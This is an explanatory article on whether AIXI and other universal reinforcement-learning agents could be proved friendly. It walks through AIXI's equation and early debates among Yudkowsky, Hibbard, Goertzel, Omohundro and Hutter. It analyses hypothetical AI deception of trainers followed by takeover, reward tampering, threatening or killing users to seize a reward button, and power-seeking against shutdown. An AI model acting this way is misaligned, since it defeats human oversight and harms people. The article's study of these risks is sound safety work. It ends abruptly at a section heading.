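# Can AIXI and Other Universal Agents Be Proved Safe or Friendly?

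## What is AIXI, and how does it choose its actions?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an artificial agent that starts out with almost no knowledge of its world, learns by acting in it, and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. No computer can run it, so researchers study it as an ideal, much as economists study a perfectly rational buyer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, treats it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

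Since the early 2000s, researchers have argued over whether anyone could prove AIXI, or some variant of it, "friendly", meaning that its behaviour would reliably serve human interests. AIXI is completely defined, so mathematicians can try to settle whether a claim that it is safe or dangerous follows from the definition and some stated assumptions. Hutter (2012) made this case in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The questions he listed as mostly unexplored included whether a pure reward maximiser would manipulate its teachers and whether it would turn out friendly or psychopathic.

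The same questions arise for all "universal agents", meaning AIXI and any variant whose hypotheses include every computable environment. They all share the mechanism described below.

### Actions, percepts and rewards

AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, which means it learns from a numerical reward. At each time step $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$ made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move its motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes either from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal.

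The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. An environment is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and gives the probability of each possible next percept. The letter μ stands for the true environment and ν for any candidate.

This notion of environment is very broad. The rule may depend on the entire history, so an action at step 3 can change what happens at step three million. The only restriction is that an action cannot change earlier percepts. Much of reinforcement learning theory makes further assumptions, such as that the agent can recover from any mistake. Leike drops that assumption because some mistakes are irreversible, such as a robot driving off a cliff. A trap is a situation that permanently lowers the reward the agent can achieve, and the general theory allows traps everywhere.

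A policy is a rule that picks an action from the history. To compare policies one needs a score, and the obvious one, the sum of all future rewards, may be infinite if the agent runs for ever. The usual remedy is to discount: a reward at step $k$ counts with a weight $\gamma_k$, and the weights add up to something finite. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history $h$ that leads up to step $t$, is then

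$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h\right],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

The value is the expected discounted sum of future rewards, divided by $\Gamma_t$ so that it stays between 0 and 1 if every reward does.

The commonest choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ for some fixed γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight; with γ = 0.999 it takes 4,603 steps. So the designer decides how far ahead the agent looks, and nothing in the theory singles out a correct answer. (Hutter's early papers mostly avoid the issue by giving the agent a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and adding up plain rewards.)

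### From a known world to an unknown one

Suppose first that the agent knows μ, so it has nothing to learn and only has to plan. It can consider every possible sequence of actions and percepts until the end of its life. These sequences form a tree. Working backwards through the tree, the agent takes the maximum over its own actions and the average over percepts, which it does not control. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax, and Hutter calls the resulting agent AIμ.

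The tree has to be deep because an action's reward may come many steps later. Hutter (2003) illustrates this with chess in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. If the only reward comes after winning a game, an agent that maximises only its next reward has no reason to prefer one opening move to another.

A real agent does not know μ. The Bayesian answer is to keep a list of candidate environments, give each a weight $w_\nu$ that expresses how plausible it is, and predict with the weighted average. This average is the Bayes mixture, written ξ:

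$$\xi(e_t\mid h,a_t)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu(h)\;\nu(e_t\mid h,a_t).$$

After each percept, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability the candidate gave that percept, then divides by the probability the mixture gave it, so candidates that predicted well gain weight. A candidate that gave the percept zero probability drops out permanently, which Aslanides's 2016 thesis, *AIXIJS*, likens to refutation in science.

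The mixture ξ assigns probabilities to percepts given a history and an action, so it counts as an environment. The agent can therefore plan in ξ exactly as AIμ plans in μ. This agent is called AIξ, and AIXI is AIξ with a specific list of candidate environments and specific starting weights.

### The universal prior

The list contains every computable environment, meaning every environment whose behaviour a computer program can generate. Hutter based the weights on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Simpler environments, meaning those that shorter programs can generate, get more weight.

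The technical notion is Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal machine $U$, a computer able to run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ output $x$. A string of a million ones has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. For a record of a million coin flips there is usually no program much shorter than the record itself. An environment has a complexity too, namely the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, and the universal prior gives it the weight

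$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)} .$$

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's starting weight, but no computable environment starts at zero. Powers of two arise naturally when $U$ is fed a random program whose bits are fair coin flips, because a given program of length ℓ then turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff defined his prior this way. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that, for sequence prediction, this version and the one built from $K$ agree up to a constant factor.

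There are many universal mixtures, because the weights depend on the choice of $U$. Changing $U$ changes program lengths by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two machines. Theorists often ignore this constant, but a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that if you take any universal mixture and mix in any environment, with any weight below 1, the result is still universal.

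The prior works very well for prediction. Solomonoff proved that if a computable μ generates the data, the mixture's expected squared prediction errors sum over all time to at most about $0.35\,K(\mu)$ plus a constant. For a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 350 plus that constant. Because the total is finite, the expected error must shrink to zero. Hutter extended this convergence result to agents that act, but it covers only the percepts that follow actions AIXI takes, so AIXI may stay wrong forever about actions it never tries.

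### The AIXI equation

Putting the pieces together for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps, Hutter writes the action at step $k$ in one line:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- The last sum runs over programs $q$. Each is a candidate world, and it counts only if $U$, running $q$ on the agent's actions, produces exactly the percepts in question. The early percepts are the ones AIXI has already received, so any program that contradicts experience contributes nothing. All of AIXI's learning happens here.
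- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of the program, where $\ell(q)$ is its length. The programs are deterministic, but chance is not missing, since a noisy environment amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones.
- The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- The alternating maxima and sums are expectimax: best action, average over percepts, best next action, and so on in chronological order.
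- "arg max" tells the agent to output the first action of the best plan. At the next step it does the whole calculation again with one more percept to go on.

The version for an endless life puts discounted rewards in the bracket and lets $m$ grow without limit.

### An example with two worlds

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, once, before its life ends. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that only two environments are possible. In environment A, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. In environment B, the rewards are swapped. A's shortest program has 3 bits and B's has 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. These programs are unrealistically short, but only the difference in their lengths affects the scaled weights.

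If the agent has to press straight away, left has an expected reward of 0.8 and right 0.2. It presses left.

Now suppose that the lamp comes on before the agent presses, and it shines red. The lamp shines red with probability 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B, and otherwise shines green.

| | Environment A | Environment B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight before | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability of red | 0.10 | 0.90 |
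| Product | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Weight after | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The products add up to 0.26, the probability that the mixture ξ gave to red. Dividing each product by 0.26 gives the last row. The expected reward is now 0.69 for right and 0.31 for left, so the agent presses right. The update changed only the weights and left the agent's goal the same.

The prior can slow this down a lot. If B's program were 10 bits longer than A's instead of 2, the starting odds would be 1,024 to 1 in A's favour. Each independent red signal multiplies the odds for B by nine, so three signals (a factor of 729) would not change the action, but a fourth would.

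In another variation, the agent can choose whether to look at the lamp, but looking takes one step without reward. If it looks, it sees red with probability 0.26 and then expects a reward of 0.69, or green with probability 0.74 and then expects 0.97. The average is 0.90, compared with 0.80 for pressing without looking. Since the reward arrives a step later, looking is better whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.89. The agent needs no added bonus for curiosity to make this choice. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI explores only as long as it expects the information to increase its reward.

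### Environments that stop

Some programs in AIXI's list of environments run for a while and then never output another percept. No algorithm can tell which programs these are, so they can't all be removed from the list. This is a form of the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no general procedure decides whether a program will finish. The list therefore has to include semimeasures, rules whose probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1.

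Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They proved that a value-maximising agent behaves exactly as if it faced that chance of entering a state where its reward is zero forever.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but half the time the environment stops before paying anything. With rewards discounted by half at each step, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the cautious policy is better. They also offer another reading, in which the missing probability expresses ignorance about what comes next rather than a chance of death, and say they know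 of no strong argument that it tracks real chances of death. The second reading seems safer for drawing conclusions about physical robots, since the missing probability comes from programs that fail to print, not from hazards in the world.

### What the theory takes for granted

The convergence results assume realizability, which means that the true environment is on the agent's list with a weight above zero. Bayesian updating only multiplies weights, so an environment that starts at zero stays at zero. In the example above, if the lamp were always red and both buttons did nothing, the agent would grow ever more confident in B and never consider the true environment.

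For AIXI the assumption looks mild, since Leike argues that current physics is computable and that nothing suggests our universe is not, which would put the real world on the list. But the theory treats the agent as standing outside its environment, and AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contains AIXI is not computable either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) extends the theory to agents that model themselves as part of the world. It describes realizability, which it calls the "grain of truth" property, as a central and non-trivial challenge for the design.

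AIXI's incomputability starts with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. One can search for shorter programs, but an even shorter one may still be running and might yet print the string, and no general method can rule that out. The sum over programs in AIXI's equation has the same problem. Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI is at least limit computable, meaning that an ordinary program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but with no general way to tell when it has settled.

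Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that infinite-horizon AIXI is not limit computable under Hutter's original definition of value. One reason is that choosing the best action can require knowing whether two actions are exactly tied, which is hard to determine. The other is that the original definition implicitly conditions on the agent surviving forever. An agent that uses a corrected definition and only has to come within some small ε of the best value is limit computable. Practical approximations exist, beginning with the one in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), but a theorem about AIXI does not automatically hold for them. Leike recommends treating AIXI as a description of strong AI that leaves out the engineering details, not as a plan for building it.

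### Where the reward comes from

The reward $r_k$ is an input that the agent receives from outside as part of the percept, and AIXI's definition does not specify how it is produced. Hutter hoped the agent would be set up so that people would eventually be the environment and would use the reward to "dictate what is good and what is wrong". The equation itself contains actions, observations, rewards, programs and their lengths, but no term for human interests.

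Observations matter to AIXI only as evidence about future reward. If two worlds return the same percepts for the same actions, every policy has the same value in both, even if people in one of them suffer somewhere the sensors and the reward signal do not reach. Any reason for AIXI to treat people well must therefore come from the rewards it expects to receive.

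## What did the early informal arguments say about AIXI and friendliness?

If AIXI treats people well only when it expects reward for doing so, its safety depends largely on whether people can arrange the rewards so that good treatment always earns more than bad treatment. A small group of researchers argued over this between about 2001 and 2012, mostly in emails and essays. Formal papers on whether such an agent would seize control of its own reward began to appear only around 2011.

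### What "Friendly AI" meant

The term "Friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses it for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns behaviour, so a Friendly AI need not have anything like human feelings of friendship. It also covers systems far beyond human ability, because Yudkowsky thought an AI might improve itself past the human level very quickly.

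Because of that expectation, he ruled out solutions that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since they would stop working as the AI grew more capable. He also held that the designer should assume nobody can constrain the AI by force. These rules exclude many ordinary engineering precautions, such as a locked room or an off switch that the machine doesn't know about.

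Yudkowsky was less definite about which behaviour counts as Friendly. He imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on, though everyone ultimately wants fewer accidents. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. A "truly perfect" one would do the right thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what the right thing was. One of his short summaries included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he meant that summary for human readers, not a machine.

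Yudkowsky knew that sceptics could attack any one-paragraph definition of friendliness. They might describe an AI that is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. He answered that everyone who hears this story recognises the behaviour as unfriendly, so people do have a standard in their heads, even if they can't write it down. An AI that fully understood that standard might need no compromises. This answer is incomplete for AIXI, because AIXI could learn to predict human judgements very well and still act only for reward.

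In 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticized the institute's guidelines for leaving the definitions of words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" to the programmers or to the AI itself. Yudkowsky's definition of friendliness also required an AI that already understood most human minds in depth, and Hibbard saw no rigorous standard for the values that would guide the AI until it reached that understanding. Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, conceded that his theory was "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a finished theory would use only things that physically exist, the sensory information the AI receives, and computations it knows how to perform.

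Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the source of the danger. Hibbard expected corporations and governments to give AIs values that served their own profit and power, and he wanted regulation to stop them. Yudkowsky was more worried that someone would get the definitions wrong by accident.

### AIXI as an "acid test"

In another 2003 debate, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AGI), Yudkowsky argued with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building a system called Novamente. Yudkowsky summarised Goertzel's position as the view that people teach an AI morality by giving it the right feedback and reinforcing the right behaviour, and that the programmers learn what they need to know along the way. Goertzel called this almost a good summary, but said it understated how uncertain he was.

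Yudkowsky objected that the programmers could follow this plan and never see a warning. He imagined a programmer who believes that morality is enlightened self-interest and that an AI's intelligence can grow only slowly. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI, tells it that cooperating is in its interest, and punishes it when it doesn't cooperate. The AI cooperates, as the programmer predicted. Then it becomes far more intelligent than the programmer thought possible and works out that it no longer needs people. It hides this and offers to design a better antibiotic if it is allowed to experiment with proteins. A year later it has turned the solar system into computing hardware.

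Without the story, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. As long as people control an agent's rewards, an agent that wants only reward does best by behaving as they wish.
2. During that time it therefore looks the same as an agent that shares their aims.
3. The people lose control once the agent is able to deceive or overpower them.
4. From then on, some course of action that is ruinous for people brings it more reward.
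5. So training by reward can seem to succeed until it is too late to correct.

Yudkowsky wanted to use AIXI to test such plans. He complained that when he criticised other designs, their inventors replied that some feature they had not yet specified would solve the problem. AIXI is fully specified, so he called it an "acid test" of intuitions. He proposed that if he could show that Goertzel's training plan would wipe out humanity when applied to AIXI, and that Goertzel had failed to notice, Goertzel should accept a "practice loss" and admit that he was not ready to build a superhuman AI.

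Goertzel did not think the test would show much. He had not thought hard about AIXI, and what he failed to spot in it said little about Novamente, which his team understood far better. He also agreed that the silent catastrophe could happen, but said that nothing he had read by Yudkowsky led to even a rough, intuitive estimate of its probability. It was not clear to him that safety required a systematic theory of AI morality, or that anyone yet knew enough to write one. He expected to learn more from experiments with working AGI systems. (Shane Legg, who later took a doctorate under Hutter, had more faith in mathematical theory, though he also went on to argue that nobody could prove an AI friendly.)

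Yudkowsky replied that someone without a theory can't know whether a theory is needed, because experience during the safe period would not reveal the mistake. He conceded that no one could formally prove how probable the failure was, because the outcome depends on how people and an AI interact. But he wrote that every human error about AI morality he had come across could end in this type of failure.

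Yudkowsky's confidence also rested on a theory he had not published, that moral goals contain a "critical string" of information too long to arise by chance. As in the universal prior, each extra bit halves the chance that a random string is right. But programmers who reward good behaviour are not picking goals at random, so Yudkowsky also needed steps 3 and 4 to reach a high probability of disaster for a trained agent.

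Even for AIXI, those two steps don't follow from the equation alone. Whether people lose control depends on the environment, including what the agent's actions can physically do. Whether AIXI tries to seize control depends on what it expects to happen if it does, and it can stay wrong about actions it has never tried. The 2003 argument gives a plausible way for reward training to fail, but it is not a proof. In 2012 an online critic complained that Yudkowsky had not produced one in nine years.

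### A game against its own copy

In the same debate Yudkowsky made a separate claim about AIXI-tl, the computable version of AIXI that Hutter designed. AIXI-tl considers only programs up to length $l$ that take at most time $t$ per step. It first searches for proofs of bounded length that a program never overstates the reward it can expect. At every step it runs all the programs that passed and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest stated reward. Each step takes time on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$. For this reason, a message in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a page on Hutter's website, describes the work as more exciting in theory than in practice.

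Yudkowsky said that some physically realisable tasks are easy for humans and yet impossible for AIXI-tl. Legg guessed that he meant questions about unprovable mathematical statements. Yudkowsky said no, and that AIXI-tl would probably beat humans at those. His example was a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. In this game two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With commonly used payoffs, the agent's reward is:

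| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Two exact copies that receive the same inputs make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each. A player who sees this cooperates. But suppose an agent treats its copy's choice as independent of its own and believes that the copy will cooperate with probability $p$. Cooperating is then worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $5p+(1-p)=1+4p$. Defecting is better for every $p$, so both copies defect and get 1 each.

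Yudkowsky argued that AIXI-tl can't represent the link between its own decision and its copy's. AIXI-tl is also too slow for its own programs to simulate, since it needs about $2^l$ times as long as any of them is allowed. This argument is convincing for a single round. In a long series of identical rounds, though, cooperating would always bring a payoff of 3 and defecting a payoff of 1. A very short program can predict that pattern, so the agent could learn to cooperate if it ever tried both moves.

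Yudkowsky said this example was not about friendliness, because reward alone defined success. It matters here because it concerns the same gap in the theory, which is that the agent's model of the world leaves out its own machinery. He illustrated this gap in a later comment, writing that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head just to see what happened.

### Would rewarding human happiness be enough?

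Hibbard proposed in 2001 that designers should build love of humans into AI. They would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Then they would hard-wire what those machines learned into more intelligent machines as the source of reward, which would be positive when people are happy and negative when they are not.

Yudkowsky attacked the proposal in a draft book chapter, asking whether a powerful AI of this kind would cover the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would not make a mistake that no human would make. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that a molecular smiley looks foolish only to someone who has the programmers' intention in mind. He argued that the young AI can't make molecular smileys, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles, and by the time it can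 make them, correction comes too late. He added that he would have liked to use AIXI as a mathematically clear example of a similar problem, but introducing it would have taken too much space.

In a reply with the same title, Hibbard (2006) restated his objection as a dilemma. He argued that if reinforcement learning can't produce real intelligence, the resulting machine is no threat, and if it can, the machine will be able to tell a smiley from a human. He thought it was inconsistent to assume that a system could be clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to make that distinction.

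On 12 June 2006 Yudkowsky had tried to answer this point by distinguishing discrimination from classification. Any competent system can *discriminate* between a smiley and a smiling human, because the two images differ, but that doesn't determine whether it *classifies* each as something to promote. His example was a training set with three human smiles marked "plus" and twelve other items, such as dogs, cats and boats, marked "minus". A rule that accepts only human smiles fits all fifteen examples, and so does a rule that also accepts smileys. The rules disagree only when smileys appear, and nothing in the new images shows which rule the programmers wanted, so more computing power doesn't settle the question.

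Hibbard replied that people constantly rely on agreement about such categories. He argued that an AI rewarded for classifying as humans do would learn the consensus, which is very clear that a smiley is not a human. By then he had replaced hard-wired recognition with a 2004 design in which the AI keeps learning to recognise happiness and the people it recognises reinforce it by agreeing. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would return, with tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" in place of the smileys.

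AIXI makes this dispute easier to judge. If a fixed happiness detector computes AIXI's reward, the detector is part of the environment, and AIXI uses its intelligence to predict the detector's output. AIXI could distinguish smileys from humans and still make smileys, because the detector rewards them. So Hibbard's two assumptions are consistent after all. But the example doesn't show that every detector has such a flaw, or that AIXI would find and exploit it in our world. Hibbard didn't claim certainty for his own design either. He doubted that perpetual friendliness could be proved and wrote that "more likely" was about the best one could do.

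### Does almost any goal favour gaining power?

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a more general reason to worry, which did not depend on a particular reward scheme or a badly chosen goal. He argued that more resources help an agent achieve almost any goal, that being switched off hinders it, and that a sufficiently capable agent will notice both facts. He concluded that such an agent will tend to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers take care to counteract the tendency. Since people own resources and can switch machines off, the agent may come into conflict with them even if it is not hostile.

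Caplan (2016), an economist who was debating the danger of AI with Yudkowsky, quotes a later version of the argument. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't hate you, but it could turn your atoms into paperclips, so it would make fewer if it left you alive. Caplan agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

Applying Omohundro's argument to AIXI takes some work because AIXI's rewards have an upper limit. Suppose AIXI already receives the maximum reward at every step and is 99.9% sure of keeping it. Acquiring more resources, however many, can then raise its expected reward by at most about 0.1%. AIXI would still pursue so small a gain, because it always takes the action with the highest expected value and gives no weight to the harm to other people. Whether it would keep acquiring resources depends on whether it expects this to make its reward more secure or to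 provoke people into interfering. Omohundro's argument does not settle the question, since we can infer little about one particular goal in an unknown environment from a claim about "almost any goal".

Goertzel thought the Singularity Institute had drawn far too strong a conclusion from arguments like these. In his 2010 essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, reposted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he called this conclusion the "Scary Idea" and described it as the claim that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. He accepted that advanced AGI carried significant risks, but wrote that he had not found a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea anywhere and that readers had to construct one themselves.

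In Goertzel's reconstruction, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so a rough copy of them might not be good enough, and an AI might improve itself too fast for anyone to correct it. His main answer was that people will design and teach an AI, not pick a mind at random. This is a fair reply to the random-string calculation but a weaker one to the silent-failure argument, which is about an agent that people have taught.

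Goertzel also asked what "provably" safe could mean. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under some assumptions, so he suggested that the phrase must mean safety that follows from mathematics plus assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. Even then, he noted, a revision of physics might make the proof irrelevant. Some readers thought he had misunderstood Yudkowsky, who in their view mainly wanted the AI to prove, before changing its own code, that the change would preserve its goals. Goertzel continued the argument with the institute's director in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), and returned to it in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), so neither side had persuaded the other.

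### Hutter on manipulated teachers and hacked rewards

Hutter had raised some of these problems himself. In his 2005 book on AIXI, he warned that a clever enough agent might earn more reward by threatening its trainers or playing on their psychology. He called this a general sociological problem that successful AI would cause, not one specific to AIXI, since any intelligence superior to humans could manipulate them.

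Hutter then considered a case without people to manipulate, for example where the rewards serve the agent's survival. In this case, AIXI might hack directly into its own reward feedback. Gaining reward by controlling the reward signal instead of doing the intended task is called reward tampering, or wireheading. Hutter thought that hacking was unlikely to improve the agent's long-term survival, and that a dead agent receives no reward. He concluded that AIXI "will probably resist", just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences.

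Some numbers help to show what this depends on. Suppose honest work brings a reward of 0.5 at every step with no risk. Tampering brings 1 at every step, but after each step the agent dies with probability $d$. With geometric discounting, honest work has value 0.5 and tampering has value

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-d)}.$$

With γ = 0.99, tampering is better as long as $d$ is below about 1%. With γ = 0.999, the limit is about 0.1%. So a far-sighted agent does resist careless tampering, as Hutter expected. But if the agent can lower $d$, say by guarding its power supply or preventing anyone from intervening, tampering becomes attractive again, and the far-sighted agent has the most to gain from these precautions. The comparison with drugs also fails here, because drugs damage the user's body, whereas fixing a reward signal at its maximum need not damage anything.

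Hutter still considered the question unresolved. The New Atlantis's coverage of his talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit described a formalism for asking whether an advanced intelligence would like drugs, procreation, suicide or self-improvement. According to someone who watched his talk at a 2010 conference, he said he could prove in some cases, but not all, that AIXI would not tamper with its reward.

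### The 2012 dispute over what Hutter had accepted

In 2012 Yudkowsky published a reply to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested building AI as a tool that gives advice instead of an agent that acts. Yudkowsky praised Hutter as a rare exception among AGI designers, writing that Hutter had specified AIXI so precisely that he was able to realise, after discussions with people from the Singularity Institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button.

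A reader who knew Hutter slightly found this hard to believe and asked for a source. Carl Shulman, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, remembered overhearing part of a conversation in which someone resisted and later agreed, but that person was Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, not Hutter. The reader then asked Hutter, who replied: "I never said that. These are mainly open questions."

Yudkowsky encouraged the reader to post the denial. He said he had noticed that Hutter tended to talk himself out of conclusions and need convincing again, and that people often misremember what they used to believe. He also accepted that his own memory might be wrong. He strongly recalled that Hutter had responded to the worry by inventing an "Azathoth Equation", a variant of AIXI that discounts the future so steeply that it stays in its box pressing its button unless it expects someone to disturb it within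 the next five seconds. Yudkowsky proposed that he and Hutter start afresh with a recorded public dialogue.

Nobody produced a record of the original conversation, so the attribution is not evidence of what Hutter believed. His denial also fits what he had published. In the 2005 passage, he accepted that AIXI might manipulate or threaten people but expected it to leave its reward feedback alone. In his 2012 survey, he likewise left open whether a reward maximiser would be friendly.

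Hutter also referred readers to his *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) for AIXI's relation to the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence grows explosively. That article distinguishes an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence and discusses whether intelligence has an upper bound. It does not prove that AIXI would or would not kill anyone.

In the variant that Yudkowsky remembered, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the next seven steps carry over 99% of the total weight, so the agent would not give up reward now for a gain a year later. But such an agent would be of little use for long tasks, and a person reaching for the plug would still fall within its horizon.

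In the exchange with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky also argued that one can easily change AIXI's equation to maximise any function of the agent's sense data, of which reward is a special case, but can't easily make it maximise something in the outside world. This is because AIXI's candidate programs may represent the world in any way at all. His example was the Game of Life, a simple grid world in which moving patterns called gliders can form. Even with unlimited computing power, he wrote, nobody knew how to specify an agent that maximises the number of gliders without fixing in advance how it must describe the grid.

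### Claims for a formal treatment to settle

The people in these debates often disagreed because they had different environments, time horizons or reward schemes in mind. To settle the matter with theorems, someone would have to make at least these claims precise and then prove or refute them:

1. Friendliness, or some useful part of it, can be defined in terms of histories, policies and environments, without relying on a reader's common sense.
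2. An agent that behaves well for as long as people control its rewards may behave ruinously afterwards, and no finite period of training can rule this out.
3. AIXI takes control of its reward signal whenever it can, or it refrains under conditions that someone can state, such as a given discount factor and risk of death.
4. AIXI does better by deceiving, threatening or killing the people who reward it than by doing what they ask.
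5. Replacing the reward with a measure of human happiness, or with a goal about the outside world, removes the motive to tamper.
6. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help a universal agent in most environments, under a stated way of counting environments.
7. A short enough horizon makes the agent harmless while leaving it useful.
8. A guarantee for an agent outside its world still holds when the agent is a physical machine that people can copy, damage or switch off.
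9. The probability of catastrophe is high, or low, under a stated distribution over designs and environments.

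## What would a theorem have to state to guarantee friendliness, and could such a theorem be impossible?

If "provably safe" means safe under reasonable assumptions, as Goertzel suggested, then much of the work of proving a universal agent safe is stating those assumptions and the conclusion exactly. This is because small changes to the wording can make a theorem false for every possible agent, or true of an agent that never does anything.

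### The parts of a guarantee

Let π be the agent's policy, $\mathcal{M}$ a class of environments and $B$ a set of bad outcomes. Many safety guarantees have roughly this form:

$$\text{for every }\mu\in\mathcal{M}:\qquad P^{\pi}_{\mu}(\text{an outcome in }B\text{ ever occurs})\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad V^{\pi}_{\mu}\ge c .$$

Here $P^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the probability when π acts in μ. In words, whichever environment in the class is the real one, the chance that a bad outcome ever occurs is at most δ, and the agent still achieves a value of at least $c$. Anyone who states such a theorem has to settle six things:

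- The agent. "AIXI" is the name of a family of agents until someone chooses the universal machine $U$ and the discounting.
- The environments. A larger class requires fewer assumptions about the real world, but it also contains more ways for things to go wrong.
- The property. The definition of $B$ can't rely on a reader's common sense.
- The probability. Apart from the size of δ, it matters whose probability it is. An agent may consider an explosion very unlikely under its own beliefs ξ and be wrong.
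- The time. "Never happens" is much stronger than "eventually stops happening".
- The capability. Without a lower limit $c$ on performance, an unplugged machine passes.

No theorem can guarantee that an agent never kills anyone in any computable environment, because in some of them people die whatever the agent does. Excluding those environments isn't enough, because two environments can look identical until the agent presses one of two buttons. In the first, the left button kills someone and the right one is harmless. In the second, the right button kills and the left one is harmless. An agent that presses left with probability $p$ kills with probability $p$ in the first environment and $1-p$ in the second, so in one of them the probability is at least 1/2. More intelligence would not help, because the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. A true theorem has to exclude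 such pairs, assume the agent has a safe alternative or someone to ask, or guarantee safety only on average over environments.

A theorem about only the long-run limit of an agent's behavior would not guarantee friendliness, because it would allow any finite amount of damage along the way. For instance, if the theorem stated that the rate at which the agent kills people falls to zero, an agent that kills everyone on its first day would satisfy it, because nobody would be left to kill.

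Even a tiny risk at each step can add up to a large lifetime risk. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion per step, independently, then the chance of at least one catastrophe over a billion steps is about 63%. Yudkowsky made the same point about AIs that rewrite their own code: if every rewrite has an independent chance of corrupting the goals, a billion rewrites make corruption nearly certain. To keep the lifetime risk within δ however long the agent runs, the risk per step has to shrink fast enough. Limits of δ/2 at the first step, δ/4 at the second, and so on would work, because they add up to δ.

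It is also easy to prove a theorem that has no bearing on friendliness. For example, in every computable environment, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward under its own beliefs. This is true by definition and doesn't establish anything about how AIXI would treat people.

A more promising theorem would state that, in every environment where a trusted person can take over at any step, the agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever causing an explosion, and its average reward eventually matches that person's. This statement is neither empty nor obviously false. Someone would still have to define "explosion", describe the environments precisely, and find an agent for which the statement holds.

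### The specification problem

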